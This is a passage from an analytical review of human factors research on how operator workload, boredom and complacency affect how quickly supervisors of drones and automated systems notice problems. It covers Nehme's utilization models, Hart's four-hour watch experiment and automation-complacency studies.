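| Three vehicle types | Longer at 80–90% than at 40–70% | Shorter at 30–40% than at 60–70% | p < 0.0001 |

Nehme treats all three overall results as significant, although the first has a p-value slightly above the usual limit of 0.05. Still, all three teams had longer delays at high utilization. Nehme's charts of average delays stop at 50 seconds, so the averages were far shorter than the lapse of nearly five minutes in the four-drone experiment.

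Part of the increase could be queue delay. Suppose that every task is a 25-second search and that operators always finish a search before dealing with a threat. A threat that appears during a search then waits 12.5 seconds on average. An operator with 85% utilization is searching 85% of the time, so the average wait across all threats is about 10.6 seconds, compared with 5.6 seconds at 45%. This five-second difference would occur even if both operators noticed every threat immediately. Real participants had good reason to interrupt a search to deal with a threat, but the measurement cannot show whether they noticed the threat and kept searching. Donmez and colleagues more cautiously call this delay "wait times due to operator attention inefficiencies", which suits the measurement better because it does not imply anything about what the operator knew.

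The direction of cause is also uncertain, because Nehme assigned people to teams, not to levels of utilization. Someone who is slow at everything will spend longer on each search, which raises their utilization, and will also reroute vehicles late. Measuring each person four times reduces this problem but does not remove it.

Nehme's equations also apply the penalty to a different kind of event from the one measured. The measurement comes from threat areas, which appear whatever the operator does, but the equations apply the penalty to events such as camera searches, which depend on her earlier work. People may well be quicker or slower to notice a drone flashing at its target than a threat area that has drifted across a line on the map.

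### Reproducing and predicting results

Nehme tested whether the penalty made the model more accurate by simulating an older experiment, in which people supervised two, four, six or eight vehicles in the kind of maze mission that Crandall and Cummings used. He ran 10,000 simulated missions with each of three penalty curves. With no penalty, the simulated operators scored higher and were busier than the real ones when they had four, six or eight vehicles. A simple parabola centred on 50% utilization made the simulation slightly more accurate. The most accurate curve had no penalty between 30% and 70% utilization, and its penalty at the two extremes was nine times the simple parabola's.

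Nehme chose that height because it minimised the error on the same scores and utilizations he was trying to reproduce, so some improvement was guaranteed. The older experiment recorded no reaction times that he could attribute to lost awareness. Anything else that slowed busy operators might have produced a similar improvement.

The results for two vehicles are evidence against the low-utilization end of the curve. The simulated operators did less than the real participants even without a penalty for low utilization, and adding one could only widen the gap. With two vehicles and no decision support, simulated utilization was two standard deviations below the real figure, and the simulated score was 1.6 standard deviations below. Nehme attributes the error partly to excessive penalties for low utilization. He also notes that the real participants made extra work for themselves, which the simulation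 did not include.

In the threat-area experiment, the simulation reproduced the average score, utilization and waiting time of all three teams within the 95% confidence intervals. This was a modest test, because Nehme had taken the inputs from the same participants. He then used data from the two-type team to predict the results of the other two teams. The prediction for five identical drones was accurate on all three measures. For the three-type team, predicted utilization was too low and the predicted score too high, because real operators spent 27.6 seconds on each search instead of the assumed 24.4. They also gave searches higher priority than the simulation did. The predicted waiting time was right only because the errors in search time and priority cancelled out.

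Donmez and colleagues report that adding the measured relation helped the simulation reproduce the data and predict results for other teams more accurately. This is stronger evidence for the penalty than the maze mission provides, because the relation came from observed delays rather than from adjusting a curve until the scores matched.

However, simulated waiting times varied less than real ones. One reason is that the program gives every operator at a given utilization the same average penalty, so it cannot produce an occasional lapse of several minutes like the one in the four-drone experiment. Designers can use the simulation to estimate the average wait, but it would understate the risk of a very long one.

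Mekdeci and Cummings (2009), in *Modeling multiple human operators in the supervisory control of heterogeneous unmanned vehicles*, extended the method to groups of operators. Their model reproduced the results of all four conditions in a team experiment, but they said they needed more data to establish whether it could predict new results. McDonald (2010), in *A Discrete Event Simulation Model For Unstructured Supervisory Control Of Unmanned Vehicles*, pointed out that earlier simulations assumed operators could clearly observe each event when it arrived. He built a version for search-and-rescue work in which the moment an event arrives is ambiguous.

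### The 70% limit

When Nehme used the simulation to choose the number of drones in a team, he ruled out any team that pushed utilization above 70%. Other researchers often cite this limit. *Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization in an Air Traffic Control Task* (Lee, Kolling and Lewis, 2011) traces it to three studies. Schmidt found in 1978 that delays in simulated air traffic control rose rapidly as utilization went from 65% to 75%. Cummings and Guerlain found in 2007 that people redirecting cruise missiles performed significantly worse above 70%. Cummings, Clare and Hart found the effect again in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (2010), in which operators used planning software to control several drones.

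Schmidt's result does not require any loss of awareness. He used a queueing model, and delays in any queue climb steeply as the server approaches full use. In the simplest textbook case, where tasks arrive at random and vary randomly in length around an average of s seconds, the average wait before service is

$$W = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\,s$$

With 20-second tasks, the wait is 37 seconds at 65% utilization, 60 seconds at 75% and 180 seconds at 90%. An operator with perfect awareness would cause the same delays. The wait rises smoothly with utilization, with no threshold at 70%, and the highest acceptable utilization depends on how long a vehicle can safely wait.

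Nehme's own data only partly support the limit. Recognition delay was significantly longer at 70–80% than at 60–70% for the team of identical drones, but for the other two teams the clear increase came at 80–90%. With all three teams combined, scores were worse at 70–80% than at 60–70%, and worse still at 80–90%.

Lee and colleagues looked for the effect in a simpler task, in which 28 students set the speeds of aircraft to prevent collisions. The students worked without pause between breaks of 8 to 30 seconds, so that their utilization since the start of each break rose from 33% to 90%. Their chance of an error rose with it along a fitted straight line:

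$$P(\text{error}) = 0.235 + 0.136\,\rho$$

This is 28% at the lowest utilization, 33% at 70% and 36% at the highest. The researchers report no test for a sudden change at 70%, but a gentle slope fitted their data well enough for them to recommend it to designers. The effects did not accumulate from one period of work to the next. However, utilization in this design always rose with time since the last break, so the researchers could not separate the effects of the two. Errors are also not the same as late recognition.

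The percentage also depends on what counts as being busy. Nehme could not always measure how long participants spent deciding on a new route, so he left that time out of the experimental figures, but the simulation could include it. The simulated operator then approached 100% utilization at about nine identical vehicles. Leaving that time out lowered utilization for the same work. Whether to count monitoring is a larger problem. According to a more recent experiment, *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, most capacity studies have mixed watching with intervening, and estimates of how many vehicles one person can supervise range from two to twelve. The experiment's 24 participants monitored between three and nine simulated automated vehicles in a suburban setting without intervening, which separates the capacity to watch from the time that interventions take.

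The 70% figure is a sensible planning margin for work made up of short, frequent tasks. It is weak evidence about when an operator loses awareness, and a control room that counts monitoring or decision time as utilization cannot adopt the figure unchanged.

### The quiet end of the curve

The hypothesis that delay is long at both ends of the workload range originates in an experiment on mice. In 1908 Robert Yerkes and John Dodson studied how the strength of a stimulus affected how quickly the mice formed a habit. Their work later gave rise to the Yerkes-Dodson law, which states that performance is best at a moderate level of arousal and worse when arousal is very low or very high. Nehme credits Donald Hebb with proposing this relationship for human performance in 1955.

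Nehme uses utilization as a proxy for arousal. He then cites research that measures situation awareness through performance, and concludes that if utilization determines performance, awareness must also depend on utilization. Both the proxy and the inference are open to doubt. A person can be alert while watching a quiet screen or half asleep while doing routine work, and performance can fall for reasons other than lost awareness, such as the queues described above. Even if the argument holds, an inverted U for performance does not imply that delay follows a parabola or is shortest at 50% utilization.

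The measurements cover utilizations from about 30% to 90%. Below 30%, the curve is an assumption. The only low band with enough data is 30–40%, where the two-type and three-type teams gave opposite results. Nehme leaves low utilization for later work and notes that the ten-minute experiment included no long idle periods. Evidence from longer sessions is also mixed. In four-hour sessions with little work, Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues found that reaction times generally fell over time, even as people became less able to keep their attention on the task.

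Later mathematical work nevertheless adopted the assumption. *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* (2013) models reaction time as a convex function of workload, one whose graph curves upwards, and again cites the Yerkes-Dodson law as justification. *Scheduling a Human Channel* (2018) treats utilization as a running measure that rises while the operator works and falls while they rest, and assumes that performance is worse when utilization is very high or very low. These models show what would follow if the curve were correct, but they do not test it.

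*Channels, Remote Estimation and Queueing Systems With A Utilization-Dependent Component* (2019), a survey of such models, includes a theorem about when to give an operator the next task. If all tasks bring the same workload, and the time each one takes is a convex function of utilization, then the policy that handles the most work gives an idle operator a new task only when their utilization is at or below some threshold. A curve that stays flat at low utilization and rises at high utilization is also convex, so the rule would still hold if underloaded operators turned out to be no slower, though there would then be no case for giving them extra work to keep them alert.

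## Four-hour watches with little to do

Nehme's ten-minute sessions were too short to show what happens to operators who have almost nothing to do for hours. At MIT, Hart (2010) had people supervise four simulated vehicles for four hours, as reported in *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*. Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues (2013) later published the results in a journal as *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*. The experiment gives good evidence about where bored operators look, but much weaker evidence about how quickly they notice a problem.

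Each operator had two unarmed drones, an unmanned boat and an armed drone, and had to find hidden targets, track them and destroy the hostile ones. Hart adapted a simulation built for ten-minute sessions by slowing the vehicles to a tenth of their speed, so that one took almost an hour to cross the map. The software released only four targets, one an hour, so that a keen operator could not find them all early. A planning program did most of the scheduling and prompted the operator to review a new plan every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on the group. Operators also identified targets, approved weapon launches and answered chat messages.

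Thirty-nine people took part, three at a time in a mock control room, each with a separate mission. Software crashes spoiled the data from nine of them. The other 30 were 19 to 32 years old, and 43% had military experience. Everyone received $125, and the best performer could win a $250 gift card. To help them pass the time, Hart gave each participant a second screen with internet access and let them read, eat, talk and use their phones.

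### Where the operators looked

A camera filmed each group throughout, and Hart sorted every moment of the recordings into three states of attention. Attention was directed when a person was only watching or using the interface, divided when they watched the interface while doing something else, such as eating, stretching or talking, and distracted when they paid the interface no attention. Three raters agreed completely on the five recordings they compared.

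On average, participants spent 34% of the session in directed attention, 22% in divided attention and 44% distracted. That 44% is about an hour and three quarters, which they spent mostly on phones, email, books and homework. The least distracted participant ignored the interface for 7% of the session and the most distracted for 79%. One participant slept for nearly half an hour.

Directed attention fell by 13 percentage points between the first hour and the second, and by another 7 points in the third. The overall average was 34%, so the hourly levels work out to about 46% in the first hour, 34% in the second, 27% in the third and 29% in the fourth. The slight rise in the fourth hour was not statistically significant.

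Hart describes this fall as a loss of vigilance, but it differs somewhat from the vigilance decrement, which can affect even people who never look away from the screen. The recordings cannot show what people were thinking, so they may have been daydreaming for some of the directed time. People with divided attention, such as someone eating crisps while looking at the map, may still notice a problem. If divided attention counts as watching, people watched for 56% of the session.

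### Work the operators made for themselves

Hart intended the required tasks to take up 15%, 10% or 5% of each operator's time, depending on the group. They took up 1.87% on average, or four and a half minutes in four hours. Average utilization was still 11.4%, about 27 minutes, because operators gave themselves more to do. On average, each participant created about 180 searches that nobody had asked for and reviewed the schedule about 190 times without a prompt, although the software prompted them to review it only about 8 to 24 times. MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag* gives the required share as 5%, which was the target for the group assigned the least work, not the measured figure.

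Hart concludes that people crave at least a moderate amount of work. An earlier experiment with the same simulation also suggests this. The software prompted people to review the plan every two minutes, and those who followed the prompts reviewed it more often than that. But the gift card offered as a prize may also explain some of the extra work. People with higher utilization found targets and destroyed hostile ones more successfully, so anyone who wanted the prize had a reason to keep busy.

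This extra work affects the delay predicted by models such as Nehme's. Under the invented penalty curve used earlier, an operator who did only the required work would notice problems about 45 seconds late, compared with about 22 seconds at 11.4% utilization.

It also defeated one purpose of the experiment. The three groups ended up with almost the same total utilization (p = 0.935), so Hart could not compare their performance at three levels of workload. She concludes that the Yerkes-Dodson curve does not hold at the low end, but the design neither confirmed nor disconfirmed that part of the curve, as she acknowledges.

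### What happened to reaction times

Mastracchio and colleagues found that reaction times to system-generated events were generally shorter later in the session. Hart reports that people with higher required utilization reacted more slowly. These findings are compatible because Mastracchio and colleagues compared earlier and later hours, while Hart compared different people.

Hart's thesis cannot confirm the change over time, because it gives only one average per person for the whole session. It covers three kinds of response:

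| Response | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Clicking a blinking button to review the plan | 8.6 s | 1.7–27 s |
| Answering a question in the chat window | 19 s | 3–48 s |
| Creating a search after a request in the chat window | 21 s | 10–30 s |

If people did get faster, practice is a plausible reason, since they had been answering the same kinds of prompt for hours. None of these times fully measures recognition delay. The last two include time spent typing an answer or setting up a search. More importantly, the system announced every event, either with a blinking button or, for chat messages, with a tone and a flashing border. An operator who has lost track of all four vehicles can still click a blinking button promptly, so falling reaction times do not show that people would have noticed a fault that triggered no alert any sooner.

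The link between required utilization and slow reactions is also hard to interpret. Required utilization depends partly on how long people spend on the required tasks, so people who do them slowly may have both higher utilization and longer reaction times. The correlations were moderate (0.44 for searches and 0.50 for chat), and the groups differed by less than one percentage point in average required utilization. Hart explains the slow reactions by a theory that attention shrinks when there is little to do, but the people who reacted slowest in her study had slightly more required work than the others, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

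Target tracking comes closer to testing whether people noticed unannounced problems. The planning program normally kept track of each target after the operator had identified it, but it could lose one, and an attentive operator could then start a search for it. In Hart's statistical model, a person with ten percentage points more directed attention kept track of targets for about 1.3 percentage points more of the available time. This suggests that watching helped a little. The evidence is weak, though, because the result was barely significant (p = 0.049) and the tracking data failed tests of two of the model's assumptions, normality and equal variance.

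### Why attention fades on a quiet watch

The psychologist Norman Mackworth began the modern study of vigilance in the 1940s, after British airborne radar operators missed submarines. In his best-known test, people spent two hours watching a pointer move round a blank clock face in small steps, and had to report its occasional double steps. They missed roughly a sixth in the first half hour and about a quarter in the second. They were watching the clock, so looking elsewhere cannot easily explain the decline.

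Hart cites two studies of simulated air traffic control that bear more directly on delay than her own reaction times do. Operators in both studies had to find conflicts between aircraft for themselves, and over two hours they became slower at detecting them and missed more.

Researchers disagree about the cause of the vigilance decrement. One explanation is that watching demands too little to hold a person's attention. The task becomes routine, the mind wanders, and the person keeps looking at the screen without taking in what it shows. In the drone example, the operator could look straight at the position error and not notice that it had reached 30 metres.

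Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews argued almost the opposite in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008). A watcher has to keep deciding whether each ordinary event is a signal, with no rest and little reward. On this view, the effort uses up mental resources faster than they recover. People do rate such tasks as demanding. Hart also describes research in which blood flow in the brain slowed steadily during vigilance tasks, which is consistent with exhaustion but does not prove it.

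If attention falls because watching exhausts people, a control room should give them breaks and avoid adding tasks, but if it falls because watching fails to engage them, an extra task might help. Hart's participants could stop watching whenever they liked and invent work for themselves, so the fall in their attention does not favour either explanation.

Researchers also disagree about how far laboratory results apply to real control rooms, as Wohleber (2019) describes in *Vigilance and Automation*. Peter Hancock attributes the vigilance decrement to typical laboratory displays, which bore people and take away their sense of control. Real displays need not do either. Warm and his colleagues reply that automation makes a decrement more likely because it turns operators into monitors, however good the display is. Wohleber cites an experiment on unmanned aircraft in which Warm's group found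 a decrement.

Boredom can also delay recognition by making people look for stimulation elsewhere. Hart quotes a former fighter pilot who flew Predator drones and said operators followed military chat rooms for some action. In a more serious case, in October 2009, the crew of Northwest Airlines flight 188 flew about 150 miles past Minneapolis while using their laptops to discuss a new scheduling system. They were out of radio contact for more than an hour, and realised where they were only after a flight attendant asked when they would land. The autopilot had kept the aircraft level and on course, so they could not tell from its motion that they should have started to descend.

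Hart reviews studies of air traffic control tasks in which people who reported more boredom also reacted more slowly. Boredom may have slowed them, but tiredness or low interest in the task could have caused both the boredom and the slow reactions.

Hart explains slow reactions with malleable attentional resources theory, which Mark Young and Neville Stanton proposed in 2002. They suggest that the supply of attention shrinks to match the demands of the task, whereas most accounts of workload treat it as fixed and assume that an easy task leaves plenty to spare. If a vehicle develops a difficult fault after a quiet period, the operator cannot expand her attention quickly enough to deal with it.

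A driving simulator study tested whether people's attentional capacity shrinks when they have little to do. Drivers were given a side task, and their number of correct answers was divided by the time they spent looking at it. When automation did more of the driving, people got fewer answers right per second of looking. Their capacity could have shrunk, or they could have had plenty of time and not hurried. If capacity does shrink, a bored operator may look at a drone on time and still take longer to understand what is wrong with it.

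### Boredom in actual operations

The watches in Hart's experiment were short by military standards. She reports that drone pilots' shifts average 12 hours in the US Air Force and 8 in the Army. *Sustaining Performance and Vigilance During Extended UAS Operations* (Kelley, Hayes and colleagues, 2020) confirms that Army schedules often still allow eight-hour shifts. Hart also cites a 2006 study of Predator crews in which 92% of pilots reported "moderate" to "total" boredom, and even a four-hour shift left crews bored and tired.

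Neither self-reported boredom nor Hart's other operational evidence shows how late anyone noticed a problem. The other evidence is a study in which a high percentage of air traffic controllers' planning or attention errors occurred when traffic was simple. If controllers spend most of their working time in simple traffic, many of their errors will happen then even if the risk per hour is low.

Real operators have more training than Hart's participants and much more at stake, and their employers may forbid phones and novels. But they face quiet shifts day after day, without a cash prize. *Boredom in the Workplace* (2016), a review of earlier research, warns that automation may be making work more tedious by removing people from direct contact with the systems they run.

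### Distracted operators who performed well

Performance was often good despite this inattention. Hart compared her participants with people who had done the ten-minute version of the simulation at 30% to 70% utilization. The four-hour sessions produced both the best and the worst scores. Over a third of the four-hour participants destroyed every hostile target, which nobody did in the ten-minute sessions, but five destroyed none.

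The comparison is rough, because there were at most two hostile targets in the quiet sessions and five in the busy ones. Destroying every target, or missing every one, is more likely with two targets than with five, and this alone would push scores in the quiet sessions towards the extremes. The results still show that long periods of low workload need not ruin performance, at least when the vehicles are slow and the software can do most of the work.

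Hart then examined the eight best performers. Her score for them combined how many targets they found and destroyed with how quickly they did so.

| Rank | Directed | Divided | Distracted | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 13% | 12% | 15% |
| 2 | 45% | 18% | 37% | 15% |
| 3 | 51% | 26% | 23% | 16% |
| 4 | 31% | 26% | 43% | 7% |
| 5 | 56% | 9% | 35% | 13% |
| 6 | 21% | 9% | 70% | 12% |
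| 7 | 17% | 15% | 69% | 9% |
| 8 | 41% | 23% | 36% | 17% |

As a group, they were distracted 41% of the time, only slightly less than the average participant. Across all participants, those with more directed attention tended to perform better, but the correlation was modest (0.37, p = 0.056).

The winner, a 19-year-old student, concentrated for three quarters of the session. The man who came second did almost as well with a very different approach. Sources differ on how much of the time he was distracted. Hart's table gives 37%, Mastracchio and colleagues say almost one-third, and MIT News gives 30% for the next-best performers in general. The 45% also given in the thesis is his directed attention. The journal article says four of the top five were distracted for more than a third of the time, while Hart's table shows three, so the article may have used a revised analysis.

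One participant spent about two hours of the session arguing about politics with another participant, with his back to the screen, but he turned round to check his vehicles about 42 times an hour. Whenever he did, the woman he was arguing with looked at a project on her laptop instead of at her mission, and she was not among the top performers.

The length of each absence matters more for delay than the total time spent looking away. Suppose an operator looks away for a share $a$ of the time, in absences that each last $L$. A problem that starts at a random moment has a chance $a$ of falling within an absence, and then waits half the absence on average before the operator looks back. Across all problems, the average wait for a look is

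$$\bar{D} = \frac{aL}{2}$$

An operator who looks away for 30 seconds in every minute keeps a vehicle waiting 7.5 seconds on average and 30 seconds at most. One who looks away for 30 minutes in every hour is distracted for the same share of the time, but keeps a vehicle waiting 7.5 minutes on average and 30 minutes at most. A half-hour nap in a four-hour session adds nearly two minutes to the average wait, even if the operator watches perfectly for the rest of the session.

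The man who came second looked at his screen about once every 86 seconds during the argument. If his checks were evenly spaced, he would have looked within about 86 seconds of any problem appearing. But Hart gives only the number of checks, so he could have made many in quick succession and left a few long gaps. He could also have looked at the screen without recognizing a problem.

This habit would have worked well enough with the drifting survey drone described earlier. To stop the drone at the boundary, its operator had to look at the position error within 200 seconds after the error began to grow. Someone who checked the error every 86 seconds would have seen it at least twice in that time. Periodic checking is sensible when problems develop slowly, but it offers little protection when a vehicle needs help within seconds.

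Inattention did unusually little harm in Hart's simulation because the vehicles moved slowly and largely managed themselves. *Modeling human attention and performance in automated environments with low task loading*, a later MIT doctoral thesis, compared a model of attention with data from a target-tracking experiment and found that reduced attention did more harm when the task was difficult. Good scores in an easy mission are therefore a poor guide to how well distracted operators would handle a hard one.

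The case for periodic checking also depends heavily on one man's performance. Nobody assigned him to check regularly, so he might have done just as well, or better, if he had ignored the argument. Mkrtchyan later modeled this kind of cyclical switching in *Modeling operator performance in low task load supervisory domains*, and Mastracchio and colleagues say that researchers still need to find the best frequency and length for the switches. The choice of distraction may matter too. *Fast forward to boredom* suggests that switching between digital media can make boredom worse, so an operator who turns to a phone for relief may return to the screen no less bored. Cummings's group later tested sound alerts to bring operators' attention back without relying on them to remember to check.

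## Missed failures in trusted automation

Hart's participants looked away from their vehicles when they had little to do. Busy people also stop checking an automated system if it seems to work well without them. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gave the first experimental evidence that this makes them miss the system's failures. *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) described a different problem that checking more often would not have solved. People had the facts in front of them but understood them too poorly to take over quickly.

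### Four engine gauges

Participants in the 1993 study worked on a simplified flight simulation with three tasks. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of a window, and switched pumps on and off to hold two fuel tanks at a set level. The third task was to watch four gauges showing temperature and pressure, with help from a computer program.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the set-up. The gauges' pointers normally wavered around the middle of their scales. Sixteen times every ten minutes, a pointer shifted away from the middle, indicating a fault. When the program detected the fault, a red light came on and the program corrected it in four seconds. When the program missed it, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had to spot the shifted pointer and press a key. Uncorrected faults disappeared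 ten seconds after they began.

Twenty-four people did all three tasks at once, in four half-hour sessions. For some, the program caught the same number of faults in every ten-minute block, either 14 of 16 (87.5%) or 9 of 16 (56%). For the others, it alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. The researchers told everyone that the program was not completely reliable and instructed them to catch whatever it missed, but also to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel.

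The researchers expected automation that behaved consistently to produce more complacency than automation that varied. They drew on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment", a fixed attitude that someone forms on first encountering a device and that similar experiences later reinforce. Users are less likely to settle on one opinion of automation that keeps changing.

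The results fitted this prediction. People with the variable program caught about 82% of the failures and people with the constant program about 33%, according to *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and the psychologist Dietrich Manzey. The gap was not significant in the first ten-minute block but was significant in all eleven later blocks. That timing supports the explanation, because the variable program had not yet changed during the first block, so both groups had been treated alike.

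For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the program off without warning, leaving the participants to catch every fault themselves. People who had used the constant program then caught more faults than before, but still fewer than the other participants.

More surprisingly, whether the constant program caught 56% or 87.5% of faults made no significant difference. The less reliable version failed about once every 86 seconds, which should have made its users wary. However, an unnoticed fault vanished after ten seconds without any consequence, so someone who was not looking at the gauges could not tell that the program had just failed. People who missed most of its failures would have continued to overestimate its reliability.

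### From missed failures to seconds of delay

Parasuraman and colleagues report that the automation's reliability had no effect on reaction time, but they could time only the failures that people caught within the ten-second limit. The result therefore doesn't rule out that complacent people notice failures later as well as less often.

A simple model shows how much this could hide. Suppose that a participant looks at the gauges once every $T$ seconds, always recognises a fault on looking, and responds at once. If $T$ is longer than the $w$ seconds for which a fault stays visible, the chance of catching it is $p = w/T$. Had the faults stayed on the screen until somebody saw them, the average recognition delay would have been half the interval between looks:

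$$\bar{D} = \frac{T}{2} = \frac{w}{2p}$$

With $w$ = 10 seconds, a detection rate of 82% implies a look every 12 seconds and an average delay of about 6 seconds. A rate of 33% implies a look every 30 seconds and an average delay of about 15 seconds. But both groups would take an average of 5 seconds to react to the failures they caught, because each of those failures was equally likely to have begun at any moment in the 10 seconds before the look.

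The estimate of 15 seconds assumes that participants looked at the gauges at even intervals. If they looked at random moments, the same 33% would imply about 25 seconds, and if a few stopped checking the gauges altogether, their delay would have had no limit. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that people noticed failures late, but it does not establish how late.

### Competition from other tasks

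The other 16 participants only had to monitor the gauges. They caught failures very efficiently, and whether the program's reliability was constant or variable made no difference. This is the most important result about workload, because the people with the least to do monitored best.

The joystick task may explain why. A target that nobody is steering visibly drifts off centre within seconds, whereas neglecting the gauges has no visible effect for minutes, and even then the participant has to look at them to see it. People who direct their attention where they can see it is needed will therefore take it away from the automated task, and will take more as the other tasks become more demanding. When there are no other tasks, watching the gauges takes attention from nothing else, so even a person who trusts the program completely may as well watch it.

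When automation reduces the demands of one task, the person turns their attention to another, so their utilization can be high throughout. Complacency of this kind is therefore not simply an effect of low workload, although it can look like one. A phone can compete for attention in the same way as a fuel gauge, which is one reason boredom over long watches and complacency are hard to tell apart in practice. The safety driver in the fatal 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, for example, had little to do and also had a phone.

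The single-task result does not show that people would watch a reliable system attentively all day. The sessions lasted only half an hour, and each fault stayed visible for ten seconds, whereas the double step of Mackworth's clock lasted only an instant. The single-task and multitask results also come from separate experiments, and only the multitask participants were told to concentrate on the joystick and fuel tasks.

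A larger experiment confirms that competition for attention matters. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) had 96 people supervise several automated displays with reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%. Everyone worked under both high and low workload, and they detected fewer failures when workload was high. They also overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. A plausible reason is that a false alarm draws attention to the display that is wrong, while a miss leaves the display looking normal.

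Reliability hardly affected the detection of failures in Foroughi and colleagues' experiment. Together with the similar result for the two constant programs in 1993, this casts some doubt on the common belief that people check automation less as it improves, at least between about 56% and 95% reliability. Driverless vehicles fail far less often than automation in that range. Nathan Bailey and Mark Scerbo found poorer monitoring in 2007 when they raised reliability closer to 100%, but experiments at such levels are difficult because each participant may encounter only one failure.

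### How much checking is enough?

The coding manual for NASA's incident database, as quoted by Parasuraman and colleagues, defines complacency partly as "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". Detection rates cannot show whether the assumption was unjustified, as Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki pointed out in *Attention and Complacency* (2000). Somebody with several things to watch cannot look at them all at once, so even a perfectly rational observer will sometimes miss a brief fault. A missed failure therefore does not prove complacency. Moray and Inagaki argued that researchers should compare how often people look at the automated system with how often an optimal observer would. In their view, only people who look less often than the optimal observer are complacent, and those who look more often are too sceptical.

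To apply this test to the gauges, one has to put a price on looking. Let $c$ be the cost of one look, in lost performance on the other tasks, and $M$ the cost of missing a fault. If the program misses faults at a rate of $\lambda$ per second and the participant looks every $T$ seconds, with $T$ no shorter than $w$, the total cost per second is

$$C(T) = \frac{c}{T} + \lambda M\left(1 - \frac{w}{T}\right) = \lambda M + \frac{c - \lambda M w}{T}$$

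If $\lambda M w$ is greater than $c$, the optimal $T$ is the shortest possible, so the observer should look every ten seconds and will catch every fault. If $\lambda M w$ is smaller than $c$, the observer should never look. The program that caught 87.5% of the faults left 2 for the participant in every ten minutes, and the one that caught 56% left 7. With the better program, looking is worthwhile only if missing a fault is more than 30 times as bad as looking once. With the worse program, the threshold is about 8.6 times.

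| Cost of a missed fault | Best policy with 2 misses in ten minutes | Best policy with 7 misses in ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 looks | Never look | Never look |
| 20 looks | Never look | Look every 10 seconds |
| 50 looks | Look every 10 seconds | Look every 10 seconds |

The researchers had asked participants to concentrate on other things and did not tell them how much a missed fault mattered, so someone who concluded that the gauges were unimportant could reasonably have ignored them. But if everyone placed the same value on a fault, at least some participants must have checked the gauges too often or too seldom. People whose program consistently missed 7 faults in every ten minutes caught about a third of them, while people whose program missed 7 in some blocks and 2 in others caught most of them. Either the second group looked more than it needed to, or the first group, which had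 the worse program, was complacent.

Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in how well they steered or managed fuel. People with the variable program had apparently caught far more failures without doing measurably worse on these other tasks, so it is hard to defend the other group's lack of monitoring as a sensible way to save attention. With so few people, though, the experiment could have missed a small difference.

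Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, derived an optimal strategy for a simulation of this kind and applied it to data from earlier experiments. According to their model, the best strategy was the same whatever the automation's reliability, as it is in the top and bottom rows of the table above. People who used constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than others, but they became more efficient over time. Bagheri and Jamieson consider this improvement inconsistent with complacency. It is evidence against the idea that checking declines as trust builds up, but weaker evidence against the broader claim that people were checking too little, because someone can improve and still remain below the optimum.

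Parasuraman and Manzey accepted much of the objection in their 2010 review. They agreed that complacency means monitoring below some standard, and that a study needs to show the poor monitoring as well as its consequences, but they replied that later studies had shown both. In one experiment on air traffic control, controllers who failed to notice a conflict that their automated aid had missed had looked at the radar display less often. In another, Elin Bahner and colleagues asked people to manage a simulated life-support system with a program that diagnosed its faults. The researchers knew which readings people needed to check to verify each diagnosis, and found that people often accepted a diagnosis without checking all of them.

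This is a better standard than a detection rate. It is fairly easy to define for a diagnosis but much harder for a control room with a dozen vehicles, where the right number of checks depends on how often each vehicle fails, how quickly the failure becomes dangerous and what else the operator could be doing. Parasuraman and Manzey also base their case partly on comparisons with manual performance. Participants in the 1993 experiment caught faults at similarly high rates when they had no program to help them. But without the program they had 16 faults to catch every ten minutes instead of 2 or 7, so even an optimal observer might have looked more often.

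Some researchers have measured complacency as an attitude instead. In *Lessons Lost Nothing Can Go Wrong Automation Induced Complacency* (2021), 40 students rated their agreement with 20 statements, and the researchers classed those who scored above the group's median as high in complacency and those below it as low. A split at the median puts about half of any group in the high category, however carefully its members check. Such a scale may help predict who will miss failures, but it cannot show whether anyone's checking is adequate.

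An operator's checking can also become inadequate without the operator changing anything. Tan and colleagues (2026) study "silent reliability degradation", in which automation gets worse without warning and people have to infer the change from scattered errors while they work. Suppose a program handles one event a minute and its error rate rises from 1 in 20 to 1 in 5. An operator who sees every error and becomes suspicious at the second one will take ten minutes on average to realise that the program has deteriorated. One who sees only a third of the errors will take half an hour on average. Until then, both may keep checking at a rate that was sensible before the change.

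### Looking without understanding

Frequent checks help only if the operator understands what they see. The out-of-the-loop problem is the difficulty people have in detecting a failure and resuming control after automation has been doing the task. In slides from 2000, Endsley divided this problem into detecting that the system has failed and working out what state it is in. The gauge experiment concerns detection, while Endsley and Kiris' experiment provides much more evidence about the difficulty of working out what is happening.

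Participants made a series of navigation decisions for a car journey, some alone and others with an expert system, a program that uses stored rules to make recommendations. The level of automation varied by group. At the lowest level, the program only gave advice. At higher levels, it chose for participants, subject to their consent or veto, and at the highest it made every decision itself. The program then failed, and the participants had to decide without it.

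People took longer to decide after the program failed, and those with lower situation awareness were slower than the rest. People who had kept more control over the decisions lost less awareness. The loss was in comprehension (level 2), not perception (level 1). People who had let the program decide everything could still report the basic facts but were worse at saying what those facts meant for the journey.

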